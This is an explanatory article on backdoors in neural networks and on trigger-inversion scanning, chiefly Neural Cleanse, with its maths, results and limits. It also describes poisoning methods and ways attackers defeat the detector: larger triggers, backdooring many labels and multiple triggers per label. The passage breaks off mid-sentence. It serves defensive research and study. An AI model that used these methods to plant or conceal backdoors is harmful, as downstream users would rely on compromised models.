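# Finding backdoors in neural networks by reconstructing their triggers, and how assumptions about the trigger limit the search

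## What a backdoor is, and how a search for its trigger is set up

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour that someone has trained or edited into the network and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The attacker chooses the trigger, which may be a patch of pixels, a phrase or a topic. The network behaves normally on inputs without it. Many security researchers call a backdoor a "trojan". One way to look for a backdoor is trigger inversion, in which the person checking a model searches for an input change that flips its outputs. They have to assume what kind of change to look for, and the search can miss the backdoor if that assumption is wrong.

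In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the attack with two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for US street signs. The street-sign network classified stop signs with a small sticker on them as speed-limit signs. When they put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign outdoors, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The US intelligence research agency IARPA later ran TrojAI, a multi-year programme in which research teams competed to tell backdoored models from clean ones. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) count 19,264 trained models, about half of them backdoored, and judge trigger inversion to be arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds.

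### A digit classifier with a white square in the corner

The simplest example is a digit classifier that Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) backdoored for their experiments in *Neural Cleanse*. It sorts greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels into ten labels, 0 to 9. The trigger is a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the bottom right corner, about 2% of the image. That corner is convenient because Gu and colleagues had checked that it is always dark in ordinary images from the same collection. If the attacker wants the classifier to label every image with the square as a 4, then 4 is the target label.

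Two numbers describe such a model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, trigger-free test images that it labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of images carrying the trigger that it assigns to the target label, and Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define it as

$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,f(T(x)) = t \;\big|\; y \neq t\,\big].$$

Here $f$ is the model, $T$ stamps the trigger onto an image $x$, $y$ is the image's true label and $t$ is the target label. The condition $y \neq t$ excludes images already in the target class. A classifier with no backdoor labels nearly all fours as 4, with or without the square, so counting those images would give it a success rate of roughly 10%.

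Wang and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 99.90% for the white square. The backdoored model's accuracy on clean images was 98.54%, compared with 98.88% for a model trained the same way on clean data, so a buyer who tests it on ordinary digits would see nothing wrong. Gu and colleagues also found little effect on clean accuracy with their own digit triggers, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of pixels. Across all 90 pairs of source and target digits, the single-pixel backdoor raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases lowered it.

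### How the backdoor gets in

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines broadly as an attack during the training stage. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers. To plant the white square, Wang and colleagues stamped it on a random subset of the training images, changed the labels of those images to the target label, and trained the network on the result. The stamped images made up 10% to 20% of the training data in their experiments. A stamped 7 with the label 4 still looks like a 7, so the network can lower its loss on that image only by connecting the square with the answer 4. Gu and colleagues saw this connection in their digit networks, where some of the first-layer filters (small pattern detectors) appeared to respond only to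 the trigger.

This is dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker attaches a wrong label. It works well but leaves evidence in the data. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) gives the example of a tweet full of hate speech labeled "no hate speech", which any human reviewer would question. Turner and colleagues measured how easily poisoned images can be found in a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. They trained a plain classifier on 1,024 trustworthy images and ranked the whole set by its loss. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 with the highest loss.

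In clean-label poisoning, the attacker leaves every label correct. For the digit classifier, that would mean stamping the square only on genuine fours. Stamping alone fails because the network can already recognise a four by its shape, so the square adds little useful information. When Turner and colleagues tried this on their images at a poisoning rate of 25%, the attack passed 50% success for only one class. They then distorted the images slightly before stamping them, either by blending them towards another class with a generative model or by adding noise computed to mislead a classifier. The labels still look right to a person, but the distortion makes the shape harder for the network to learn from, so it relies on the easier trigger instead. Both methods produced working backdoors.

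An attacker can also plant a backdoor without touching the training data. Reese and colleagues list attacks that edit the weights directly and others that build the backdoor into the network's architecture. These routes matter less to someone who has only the finished model than to someone auditing a dataset. The person with only the model has no labels to inspect, so they look for the input change that forces the answer.

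### What the person scanning has, and lacks

Gu and colleagues describe two ways a user can acquire a backdoored model. The user may pay an outside firm to train a model, or may download a trained one and adapt it. In both cases the user tests the model on data the attacker has not seen and accepts it if its accuracy is high enough. TrojAI concentrated on inspecting models after training because organisations often take models from vendors and public repositories and know little or nothing about how they were made.

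Huster and Ekwedike (2021), in *TOP*, describe a setting in which the attacker completely controls the training data and the training procedure. The defender has the trained model, including its weights, and a small clean set of correctly labelled inputs without the trigger. The defender does not have the training data or any example of the trigger, and does not know whether a backdoor exists or which label it targets.

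With the weights, the defender can calculate how the output responds to any small change in the input. They can try candidate triggers on the clean set, which does not need to be large. The set's main weakness is that it contains no triggered inputs, so the defender has to construct every triggered input used in a scan.

### Triggers and adversarial examples

Even a network trained without an attacker's involvement can misclassify an input that someone alters slightly after training. Such an input is called an adversarial example. According to Wang and colleagues, an adversarial change is computed for one image and does not work on others, whereas the same white-square trigger makes a backdoored network classify a 7, a 2 or a 9 as a 4. They add that, unlike a backdoor, an adversarial attack requires no tampering with the model.

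An input change that works on nearly every image is not by itself evidence of an attacker. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single, barely visible change can make an untampered classifier mislabel most natural images. In practice, clean and backdoored networks differ more in degree, in how often a change computed for one image also works on others. Huster and Ekwedike computed adversarial changes for individual clothing images and added each one to other images. This altered the predicted label in 8% of pairings in their two clean networks, and in 30% to 81% of pairings, depending on the network, in eight backdoored ones. Their explanation is that the common kinds of trigger amount to a universal perturbation built into the model, which a search starting from any one image tends to find.

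The TrojAI organisers had trouble throughout with the boundary between backdoors and ordinary model flaws. Some detectors flagged models that were merely inaccurate, so the organisers trained their test models to be as accurate, and as resistant to adversarial examples, as they reasonably could. A company scanning a model from elsewhere has no control over how it was trained.

### The search as an optimisation

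Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, state the task generally. There is a set $Z$ of candidate triggers, and each candidate $z$ has a rule $T_z$ for applying it to an input. For a target label $t$, the search succeeds if it returns any candidate whose attack success rate reaches a chosen threshold. It need not return the trigger the attacker planted, since a trigger of another shape or colour also counts if it produces the same behaviour.

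The set $Z$ is the trigger form, the kind of input change that the search allows. How much depends on it is easiest to see from the crudest possible method, which is to draw candidates at random and test each one. Hwang and Seok show that if a fraction $\rho$ of the draws would work, then

$$L = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\rho}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta} \right\rceil$$

draws are enough to keep the chance of failure below $\delta$, provided that each candidate is tested on enough inputs. With one working candidate in a million and a 5% tolerance for failure, that comes to about 3.7 million candidates. If the trigger form contains no working candidate, $\rho$ is zero and no amount of drawing helps.

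Practical methods replace blind drawing with an optimisation. In outline, they solve

$$\min_{z \in Z}\;\; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(f(T_z(x)),\, t\big) \;+\; \lambda\, s(z),$$

where $X$ is the clean set, $\ell$ is the loss towards the target label, $s(z)$ is the size of the candidate trigger and $\lambda$ sets how heavily size counts. (Neural Cleanse is the case where $z$ is a patch and $s$ is, roughly, its area.) The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target. It is 4.6 when the model gives label 4 a probability of 1%, and 0.01 when the probability is 99%.

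Without the size term, a complete, well-formed 4 painted over every image would solve the problem, but this would be useless for finding a backdoor because any competent digit classifier would label the result 4. If $\lambda$ is too large, the optimal trigger is empty. Between these extremes, the search exposes the backdoor, because a 16-pixel square is enough to produce a label that would otherwise require a much larger change.

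Most methods use the gradient to get from a random starting point to a good candidate. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each adjustable number, and a small step against it lowers the loss. Training adjusts the weights this way, while trigger inversion keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the trigger. This works directly for images because a pixel can be made slightly brighter.

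Triggers are harder to reconstruct in text. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by an embedding, a vector of numbers. The gradient may show which way to move an embedding, but there is usually no token where it leads. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) describes two earlier ways around this. One optimises weighted mixtures of tokens, and the other optimises the embeddings without requiring them to match real words during the search. *CSO-LLM* (2026) builds the trigger one token at a time. For each possible target class, it scores every token, keeps the best few, tries extending each by another token, and stops when a longer phrase no longer improves the score by much.

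Reese and colleagues describe two families of methods that start from the network's internals rather than its input. One looks for individual neurons whose activation switches the output, then constructs an input that activates them. The other places its constraints on the network's internal representations. Both families also have to assume something about the trace that a trigger leaves.

### Four choices

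Anyone running the optimisation must first decide where the trigger goes, how to measure its size, which inputs it must work on and which output it must produce.

In the digit example, the trigger occupies the same pixels in every image, and a search that assumes this can find it. NIST describes trigger reconstruction in general as assuming a fixed location. TrojAI included triggers that broke this assumption. Some worked only on one part of the object in the picture, such as the bottom left of a traffic sign. Others were colour filters, like those in photo apps, which change the whole image and so have no location. In text, the attacker's phrase might appear anywhere in the input.

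The measure of size has to suit the kind of trigger. Huster and Ekwedike limit the number of changed pixels when they look for stickers, and the strength of the change when they look for faint watermarks. A colour filter changes almost every pixel by a large amount, so it is very large by both measures even if the filter is simple. For filters, they limit the filter's coefficients instead, and found that this markedly improved detection of models with filter triggers. In general, they advise making the set of candidate triggers as small as possible while still including the real one, which is hard to do when nobody knows what the real trigger is.

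Neural Cleanse requires a trigger that flips inputs from all the other labels, but an attacker can plant a backdoor that affects only some of them. In many TrojAI models the trigger affected a single source class. The organisers ensured this by also stamping the trigger on training images of other classes and leaving those labels correct. If the white square turned only sevens into fours, it would flip about one in nine of the images that are not fours, so a search that requires 99% of them to flip would reject the planted trigger even if it found it. Searching each pair of source and target classes separately avoids this problem but takes 90 searches instead of ten.

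The defender does not know the target label, so they run a separate search for each of the ten digits. For a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, which Wang and colleagues also scanned, this takes 1,283 searches. The procedure also relies on there being a single target label, which is not always the case. Gu and colleagues trained a digit network in which the trigger raised every answer by one, so that a 3 became a 4, and it gave the attacker's answer on more than 99% of triggered images. In other TrojAI models, the forced output was not a label. An object detector failed to mark a zebra that carried the trigger, and a language model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised a fictional product. A defender cannot run a separate search for every sentence a language model might write.

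## Neural Cleanse: searching an image classifier for a small patch

Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) searches, for each label in turn, for a patch that covers the same pixels in every image and makes the classifier assign that label to images from all the other labels. It flags a label as suspicious if the trigger recovered for it is much smaller than the rest.

Even in a clean network, the search can find a trigger for every label if it may change enough of the image. A working trigger for label 4 is therefore not evidence of a backdoor until we compare its size with the sizes of the triggers for the other nine labels.

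### The backdoor as a shortcut

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label. To make the network label a 7 as a 4, someone has to change enough pixels to move the image into the region for 4. A single change that also works on a 2 and a 9 usually has to be larger. A backdoor provides a shortcut, which Wang and colleagues picture as an extra dimension of the space. Adding the white square moves an image a short way along that dimension, which is enough to reach the region for 4 whatever digit the image shows.

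This puts a limit on how large the smallest working change can be. Let $\delta_{\forall \to t}$ be the least change that sends images of every other label to the label $t$, and let $|T_t|$ be the size of the planted trigger. The planted trigger is itself a change that does this, so the least change cannot be larger:

$$\delta_{\forall \to t} \;\le\; |T_t|.$$

For the digit classifier with the 4-by-4 square, the least change is at most 16 pixels. That much follows from the definition of a backdoor, as long as the trigger works on all images. To detect the backdoor, Wang and colleagues need a second inequality as well:

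$$|T_t| \;\ll\; \min_{i \neq t}\, \delta_{\forall \to i}.$$

In words, the planted trigger must be much smaller than the smallest change that leads to any other label. Wang and colleagues argue that attackers will keep triggers small to avoid notice, but this is a guess, and no definition guarantees it. The smallest change needed to reach another label also depends on the task, because classes that look very different take a bigger change to confuse. An attacker can make the planted trigger stand out less by enlarging it or by backdooring many labels, and both eventually defeated the outlier test in the 2019 experiments.

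Nobody can compute $\delta_{\forall \to t}$ exactly for a real network. A gradient search finds a change that works, but the size of that change is only an upper bound on the least change. If the search for the target label finds only a large trigger, that label will look ordinary even though a 16-pixel trigger exists.

### The mask and the pattern

Wang and colleagues describe a trigger by two arrays. The pattern $\Delta$ gives a colour for every pixel of the image. The mask $m$ gives a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which is how strongly the pattern overwrites the image there. The stamped image $x'$ is a blend of the two:

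$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\, x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\, \Delta_{i,j,c}.$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the pixel's row and column, and $c$ is the colour channel (red, green or blue). All the channels of a pixel share one mask value. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged, and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern. For example, if a pixel has brightness 0.2 (where 0 is black and 1 is white) and the pattern is white at that point, a mask value of 0.5 gives a brightness of $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.6$. The planted white square corresponds to a mask of 1 at 16 pixels and 0 at the other 768.

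Mask values between 0 and 1 let the search fade a pixel in or out gradually, which gives it a gradient to follow. A mask of only zeros and ones could describe a patch like this one, which overwrites each pixel completely or leaves it alone, but it would provide no gradient. In Wang's *visualizer.py* (2018), the program that runs the search, the optimiser adjusts an unrestricted number for each mask value, and an S-shaped curve (a rescaled hyperbolic tangent) converts that number to a value between 0 and 1. The program treats the colours of the pattern in the same way.

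The mask spans the whole image, so the person scanning does not have to guess the patch's position or shape. They do assume that a single mask and a single pattern work for every image, and therefore that the patch is always in the same place.

The size of a trigger is the L1 norm of its mask, which is the sum of the mask's entries because none are negative. The white square has a norm of 16, and so would a patch that half-overwrites 32 pixels. Colour doesn't affect the norm, so a black square of the same size would also have a norm of 16.

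### Small enough, but still effective

For each label $t$, the search solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\;\; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(f(x'),\, t\big) \;+\; \lambda\, \lVert m \rVert_1,$$

which is the general objective with the mask norm as the measure of size. The loss $\ell$ is again the negative logarithm of the target label's probability, known as the cross-entropy.

The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalizes the trigger's size relative to its effectiveness. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, removing one fully overwritten pixel from the mask reduces the size penalty by 0.01. If removing it also lowers the target label's probability from 99% to 98%, the cross-entropy rises by about 0.01, so the total loss stays about the same. The search would remove the pixel if $\lambda$ were larger and keep it if $\lambda$ were smaller.

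A value of $\lambda$ that works for one model may not work for another, because the masks in the 2019 experiments ranged from a dozen pixels to several thousand. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the trigger keeps flipping more than 99% of the clean images. The program starts with $\lambda$ at zero, so it first looks for any trigger that works, however large. After ten rounds in a row with a success rate of at least 99%, it sets $\lambda$ to a small starting value. It then multiplies $\lambda$ by 1.5 after every ten successful rounds in a row and divides it by about 1.84 after every ten unsuccessful ones. The mask shrinks until the trigger begins to fail, grows a little, and shrinks again.

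The program saves the smallest mask so far that has met the 99% threshold and returns it at the end. By default, it stops after twenty consecutive rounds that each fail to shrink this mask by more than 1%, provided that $\lambda$ has both increased and decreased by then. Wang and colleagues report that detection is not sensitive to the exact threshold.

Because of this schedule, the search usually ends with a highly effective trigger for every label, whether or not an attacker has targeted it. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) measured this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Neural Cleanse produced triggers with success rates above 99% on both clean and backdoored models, and the rates for backdoored and ordinary classes differed by less than one percentage point. Success rates therefore cannot distinguish backdoored classes from ordinary ones, so the decision depends entirely on the size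 of the masks.

### Deciding which label stands out

After one search per label, the person scanning has a list of mask norms and has to decide whether the smallest is abnormally small. Wang and colleagues use a standard test for outliers. If $L_i$ is the mask norm for label $i$, its anomaly index is

$$\text{index}_i = \frac{|L_i - \operatorname{med}(L)|}{1.4826 \times \operatorname{med}_j\,|L_j - \operatorname{med}(L)|},$$

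where $\operatorname{med}$ is the median. They flag a label if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median.

Suppose that the ten searches on a digit classifier return masks with norms of 14, 55, 58, 62, 66, 69, 70, 73, 75 and 81. The median is 67.5, and the distances of the norms from it, sorted, are 1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 5.5, 5.5, 7.5, 9.5, 12.5, 13.5 and 53.5. The median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 6.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826, which puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve, gives 9.64. The smallest norm, 14, is 53.5 below the median, so its index is 53.5 / 9.64 = 5.55. This is well above 2, so the test flags the label.

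The other labels all have indices well below 2. The label with a norm of 55 has an index of 1.30, and the label with a norm of 81 has an index of 1.40. The test would not flag the second label even if its index were above 2, because a label that is unusually hard to reach gives no reason to suspect a backdoor.

The same test would be weaker if it used the mean and standard deviation. The ten norms have a mean of 62.3 and a standard deviation of 17.7, so the norm of 14 would be only 2.7 standard deviations below the mean. The outlier lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation, but has little effect on the medians.

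If the 14 were 52 and the other nine norms stayed the same, the median would still be 67.5 and the scaled deviation 9.64, but the index would fall to 15.5 / 9.64 = 1.61. The test would miss the backdoor, even though the target label would still have the smallest mask of the ten. With these nine other labels, the test flags the target label only if its norm is below about 48. That cutoff would be lower if the other norms were more spread out, so how small a trigger must be for the test to catch it depends on labels the attacker did not target.

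The test also needs a fair number of labels. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) prove that it can never flag a model with only two, such as a spam filter, however obvious the backdoor. The median of two norms is halfway between them, so both are equally far from it, and the median absolute deviation is that same distance. The index divides each norm's distance from the median by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, so it is always 1 / 1.4826, or 0.67, whatever the norms are.

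### Six backdoored models

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models. They trained four of them on poisoned data, following the BadNets attack of Gu and colleagues. For each of these four, they picked a target label at random, and the trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner covering roughly 1% to 2% of the image. The four models classified handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and faces (YouTube Face and PubFig). For PubFig, which has only 5,850 training images, they started from a 16-layer face-recognition network and retrained its last four layers.

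The other two models came from Liu and colleagues, who had published a different method, the Trojan Attack, in 2018. Rather than choosing a trigger freely, the attacker picks particular neurons inside a trained network and designs a trigger that activates them as strongly as possible. This links the trigger more strongly to the network's internals, and the attack does not need the original training data. Trojan Square has a square trigger in the bottom right corner, and Trojan Watermark has a trigger made of text and a symbol that looks like a watermark. Each trigger covers 7% of the image.

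The table gives the 2019 figures for all six. The last two columns list the mask norms of the attacker's trigger and of the trigger that the search returned for the target label.

| Model | Labels | Image size | Attack success rate | Planted trigger | Recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 28 × 28 | 99.90% | 16 | 12.00 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 32 × 32 | 97.40% | 16 | 14.71 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 55 × 47 | 97.20% | 25 | 22.79 |
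| PubFig | 65 | 224 × 224 | 97.03% | 576 | 171.11 |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 224 × 224 | 99.90% | 3,481 | 311.24 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 224 × 224 | 97.60% | 3,598 | 574.24 |

Wang and colleagues scored each model by the anomaly index of the label with the smallest mask. All six backdoored models scored above 3, and their clean counterparts all scored below 2. The target label had the smallest mask in every backdoored model, and that mask was far smaller than the median for the other labels.

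For these runs, Wang and colleagues used the training images as the clean set, which is more than most people scanning a model would have. They repeated the experiment with half of the test images and got the same separation between backdoored and clean models. For PubFig, that meant 325 images of 65 people, or five per person on average. The method also worked with patches other than a plain white square. It flagged all four BadNets models when the patch was a square of randomly coloured pixels, and in the traffic-sign model it handled triangles and checkerboards.

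However, the experiments used only six backdoored models, and only five distinct clean ones because the two Trojan Attack models started from the same network. The four backdoors that Wang and colleagues planted all used the kind of trigger the method assumes. The experiments are good evidence that a small fixed patch leaves a detectable trace in networks like these, but they cannot establish how often the method would wrongly flag clean models in a large collection.

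### Wrongly flagged labels

In four of the six models, the test flagged only the target label. It also flagged 23 labels that no attacker had targeted in the YouTube Face model, and one in Trojan Square. Wang and colleagues do not consider these extra flags a serious problem. They argue that it is useful to know about these labels because they really are easier to reach than the others, and that repairing them along with the target label reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The true target had the smallest mask in both models, so the person scanning can also rank the flagged labels by mask size.

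A false flag does more harm when the model is clean, because one flagged label is enough for the method to report a backdoor. Wang and colleagues say that a label with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, assuming the norms follow a bell curve. Even under that assumption, about 2.3% of ordinary values lie more than two standard deviations below the median, so the chance of a false flag grows with the number of labels. If the norms were also independent, a clean model with ten labels would have at least one flagged label about 21% of the time. With 43 labels, as in the traffic-sign task, this would happen about 63% of the time.

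Real norms need not follow a bell curve. A bell curve would put about 29 of the YouTube Face model's 1,283 labels below the cutoff, but the clean model had none there. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports that the threshold of 2 flagged six out of ten clean traffic-sign models built on MobileNet, a compact type of network. So the 95% is not an error rate that applies across different kinds of model. It is safer to run the search on several models known to be clean, with the same design and task as the one being tested, and see what indices they produce, but this requires having such models or being able to train them.

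### How well the recovered trigger matches the planted one

The outlier test uses only the size of the recovered trigger, but its appearance matters for learning what the attacker planted. In the four BadNets models, the recovered trigger appeared in the same corner as the planted one and looked roughly like it. Several pixels of the square were missing in the digit classifier, and many of the recovered pixels were not white in the models that take colour images. The recovered triggers were at least as effective as the originals, with success rates above 97.5% in all the models, compared with 97.0% for the planted ones.

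Wang and colleagues give two reasons why the reconstructed triggers differ from the originals. A network trained on a white square may not learn its exact shape and colour, so the trigger that activates the backdoor most efficiently can differ slightly from the attacker's. The size term in the objective also removes any pixel the backdoor doesn't need. On PubFig, for example, a mask with a norm of 171 was enough to activate the backdoor, although the planted square had 576 pixels.

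In the two Trojan Attack models, the recovered triggers did not look like the planted ones and appeared in other parts of the image. They were also much smaller, by a factor of about eleven for the square and six for the watermark. (Wang and colleagues write that both were at least ten times smaller, which does not agree with the norms they report for the watermark.) Their explanation is that an attack aimed at particular neurons inevitably disturbs others, so a wide range of patterns sets off the backdoor, and the search returns the smallest it can find. The triggers recovered from the first four models would help a security guard know what sticker to watch for, but those from these two would be misleading.

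To see whether the recovered trigger works the same way inside the network as the planted one, Wang and colleagues looked at the second-to-last layer. They ranked its neurons by how differently they respond to clean and triggered images and kept the top 1%. The attack still worked when they set all the other neurons in the layer to zero. In the digit classifier, the average activation of the top neurons was 1.19 on clean images, 4.74 with the planted trigger and 4.20 with the recovered one. In Trojan Square, the figures were 2.14, 17.11 and 8.10. The recovered trigger activated the backdoor's neurons in both models, but in Trojan Square only about half as strongly as the planted trigger did.

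They then listed the top 1% of neurons for each trigger separately and measured the overlap as the number of neurons in both lists divided by the number in either. The overlap was between 0.58 and 0.89 in the BadNets models but only 0.10 and 0.12 in the Trojan Attack models, where the recovered trigger reaches the target label largely through different neurons than the original trigger does.

This mismatch does not harm detection. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that backdoor training creates a region in the network's internal representation that many different inputs can reach, so a scanner only has to find one such input. The mismatch matters more for repair, where a defender uses the recovered trigger in place of the planted one.

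### Running time and a shortcut

A scan takes longer when the model has more labels. On the YouTube Face model, the search averaged 14.6 seconds per label on an Nvidia Titan X graphics card, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 labels. Each search is also slower for larger networks and images. Wang and colleagues put a full scan of the Trojan Attack models at up to 17 days, or about nine minutes for each of the 2,622 labels.

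Neural Cleanse saves time by completing the search only for the most promising labels. The search finds an approximate trigger in the first few rounds and spends most of the remaining ones refining it. A label whose final mask is small therefore tends to look promising early, so the search can be stopped for the rest.

In the shortened version, the program runs the search for all labels together and ranks them by mask norm after each round. It compares the 100 labels with the smallest masks to the 100 from the round before. Once the two lists share more than 50 labels for ten rounds in a row, it stops and runs the full search on only the current top 100 and another 100 labels chosen at random. The random group is needed to estimate the median and spread of mask norms for ordinary labels, because the top 100 were selected for their small masks.

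On YouTube Face, the first stage took 35 minutes and the second took 44, for a total of 1.3 hours, 75% less than the full scan. The shortened scan still flagged the target label, with an index of 3.92 compared with 3.91 for the full scan, and it wrongly flagged nine labels instead of 23. Wang and colleagues also used the shortened scan on the two Trojan Attack models and their clean original. The target label might rank too low early on and be dropped before the full search. In the YouTube Face model, its rank settled after about 12 rounds, shortly after the point where the program stops.

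The method is still slow on newer hardware. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, timed it on a machine with two Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards. A scan took just under four minutes for a digit classifier, 73 minutes for a traffic-sign model with 43 labels, and more than 24 hours for an object classifier with 200 labels. A company that checks a few models before deploying them can wait that long, but a public repository that receives thousands of models could not scan them all.

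### Small patches in other networks

Later researchers have run Neural Cleanse on more models than Wang and colleagues did, and the result has held up for the original case, a patch in a small digit classifier. Yu and colleagues tested 20 backdoored and 22 clean digit classifiers, and the method correctly identified all 42 as backdoored or clean.

Deeper networks have proved harder for Neural Cleanse, even when the trigger is exactly the kind it assumes. Qiu and colleagues tested the published code on four large designs with between 19 and 152 layers. For each design, they trained one clean and one backdoored model on traffic signs, and another such pair on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The triggers were a white square and a white triangle, each covering 3.5% of the image, and every backdoor had a success rate above 99%. Neural Cleanse correctly distinguished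 the clean model from the backdoored one in only one of the eight pairs, the shallowest design trained on CIFAR-10. It flagged both models in two pairs and neither in the other five.

The gap between the indices of the clean and backdoored models shrank as the networks got deeper. Qiu and colleagues suggest that deep networks extract more abstract features, which makes the trigger harder to reconstruct from the output. They tested one pair of models per combination, so their results do not give a failure rate. The search settings may also have caused some of the failures. Reese and colleagues note that trigger inversion often needs careful tuning before it converges on a meaningful pattern. Whatever caused the failures, a person scanning a 150-layer network cannot rely on the 2019 results, which came from networks of four to 16 layers.

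Detection rates also fall when the attacker does not use a patch. Yu and colleagues pooled up to ten kinds of attack, most of which did not use a small patch, on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and a 200-class set of object photographs. They tuned Neural Cleanse's threshold for each combination of network and dataset to give it the best chance. It detected between 53% and 70% of the backdoored models, depending on the dataset, and wrongly flagged between 13% and 18% of the clean ones.

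## Where the small-patch assumption fails

Neural Cleanse was built to find small patches, and each of the 2019 models had a single trigger that worked on images from every class. Wang and colleagues also tested their method on models that each broke one of these conditions.

### Larger patches

Neural Cleanse enlarged the white square in the traffic-sign model from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16, a quarter of the image. The recovered trigger grew with the planted one. Up to 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, the target label's mask was small enough for the outlier test to flag it. Above that size, the mask's norm was similar to those of the other labels, so the test missed it. The largest detectable trigger covered 18% of the image in the digit classifier and 39% in the YouTube Face model.

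Wang and colleagues argue that the masks for ordinary labels, which set the limit, get larger as the number of labels grows. A trigger for an ordinary label has to move images from every other class and outscore every other label, which gets harder with each extra label. A planted trigger can then be larger and still stand out. The three figures are only weak evidence for this. The traffic-sign model has four times as many labels as the digit classifier but almost the same limit, and the face model differs from both in its images and network as well as its number of labels.

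The limit may also be lower than 19% in practice. In *TABOR*, which presents a rival method, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran Neural Cleanse on traffic-sign models whose triggers were white squares and Firefox logos, from 6 by 6 to 14 by 14 pixels. It often missed the backdoor, and it flagged a clean model.

### Several backdoors in one model

The outlier test works only if most labels are not backdoored. In the earlier example with ten labels, the one backdoored label had a mask norm of 14 and an anomaly index of 5.55. If the attacker also backdoors the three labels with the next-smallest norms, so that all four have a norm of 14, the median stays at 67.5, but the scaled deviation rises from 9.64 to 15.57 and the index falls to 3.44. With five backdoored labels, the median lies halfway between the two groups, and the backdoored labels are no further from it than the ordinary ones. Their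 index is 0.67, the same as in a model with only two labels.

In the 2019 experiments, the test failed before half the labels were backdoored:

| Model | Labels | Largest patch detected | Most backdoored labels detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 18% of image | 3 (30%) |
| GTSRB | 43 | 19% of image | 8 (19%) |
| PubFig | 65 | not reported | 24 (37%) |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 39% of image | 375 (29%) |

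An attacker can add more backdoors to a network with little loss of performance. Wang and colleagues found that the digit, traffic-sign and PubFig networks could learn a separate trigger for every label without losing accuracy. The attack success rate dropped noticeably only in the YouTube Face network, once more than 15.6% of the labels had triggers.

The search kept working after the test failed. In the traffic-sign model, it recovered the correct trigger for every backdoored label, and these triggers were all smaller than the ones it found for ordinary labels. Someone who sorted the recovered triggers by norm and inspected them could still have found the backdoors. If every label has a backdoor, though, there are no ordinary labels to compare against.

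One way around this is to judge each label on its own, as Harikumar, Rana and colleagues (2022), in *Defense Against Multi-target Trojan Attacks*, do. They take a single clean image and search for a change that moves it to a given class, then paste that change onto a second set of images. If the change is specific to the first image, the model's answers for the others stay spread over many classes. If it is a trigger, nearly all the answers are the target label. They measure the spread by its entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree. For a trigger that works on a share $1-\delta$ of images in a model with $C$ classes, the entropy is at most

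$$-(1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta) \;-\; \delta \log_2\frac{\delta}{C-1}.$$

With ten classes and a success rate of 90%, the entropy of the model's answers is 0.79 bits, compared with 3.32 bits if the answers are spread evenly. The method flags any class whose recovered change is below the threshold.

Harikumar and colleagues tested the method on models in which 70% of the classes (30% for faces) had their own trigger, which the attacker could place anywhere in the image. It correctly classified every model as backdoored or clean, while Neural Cleanse identified none of the backdoored models and flagged the clean ones. However, they tested only three models for each of four datasets. The method was also less reliable at identifying the target classes among traffic signs and faces, where it often flagged classes that resembled a real target.

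Instead of assuming that few labels are backdoored, this method restricts the search to triggers that change a single region covering at most a quarter of the image. When Harikumar and colleagues removed that restriction in a test on a set of small colour photographs, the method no longer detected the backdoored model.

An attacker can also give a single label several triggers. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in the traffic-sign model, at the corners, the edges and the centre, all leading to the same label. One run of the search recovered only one of them, because the objective favours small masks and one square is enough to flip the images. This still detects the backdoor, but someone who removes only the recovered trigger may wrongly think the model is safe. Wang and colleagues needed three rounds of searching and repairing to bring the success rates of all nine below 5%.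 Guo and colleagues tested two models, each with two triggers for one label. After they removed the first trigger, Neural Cleanse did not find the second in either model, and their own method found it in only one.

### Triggers that work on only some classes

A search over pairs of source and target classes can find a trigger that works on one or several source classes, because it uses images from only one source class at a time. Wang and colleagues used this search to detect a backdoor for one pair in a digit classifier.

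For $N$ labels there are $N(N-1)$ pairs. At the 14.6 seconds per search that Wang and colleagues measured on YouTube Face, the costs would be:

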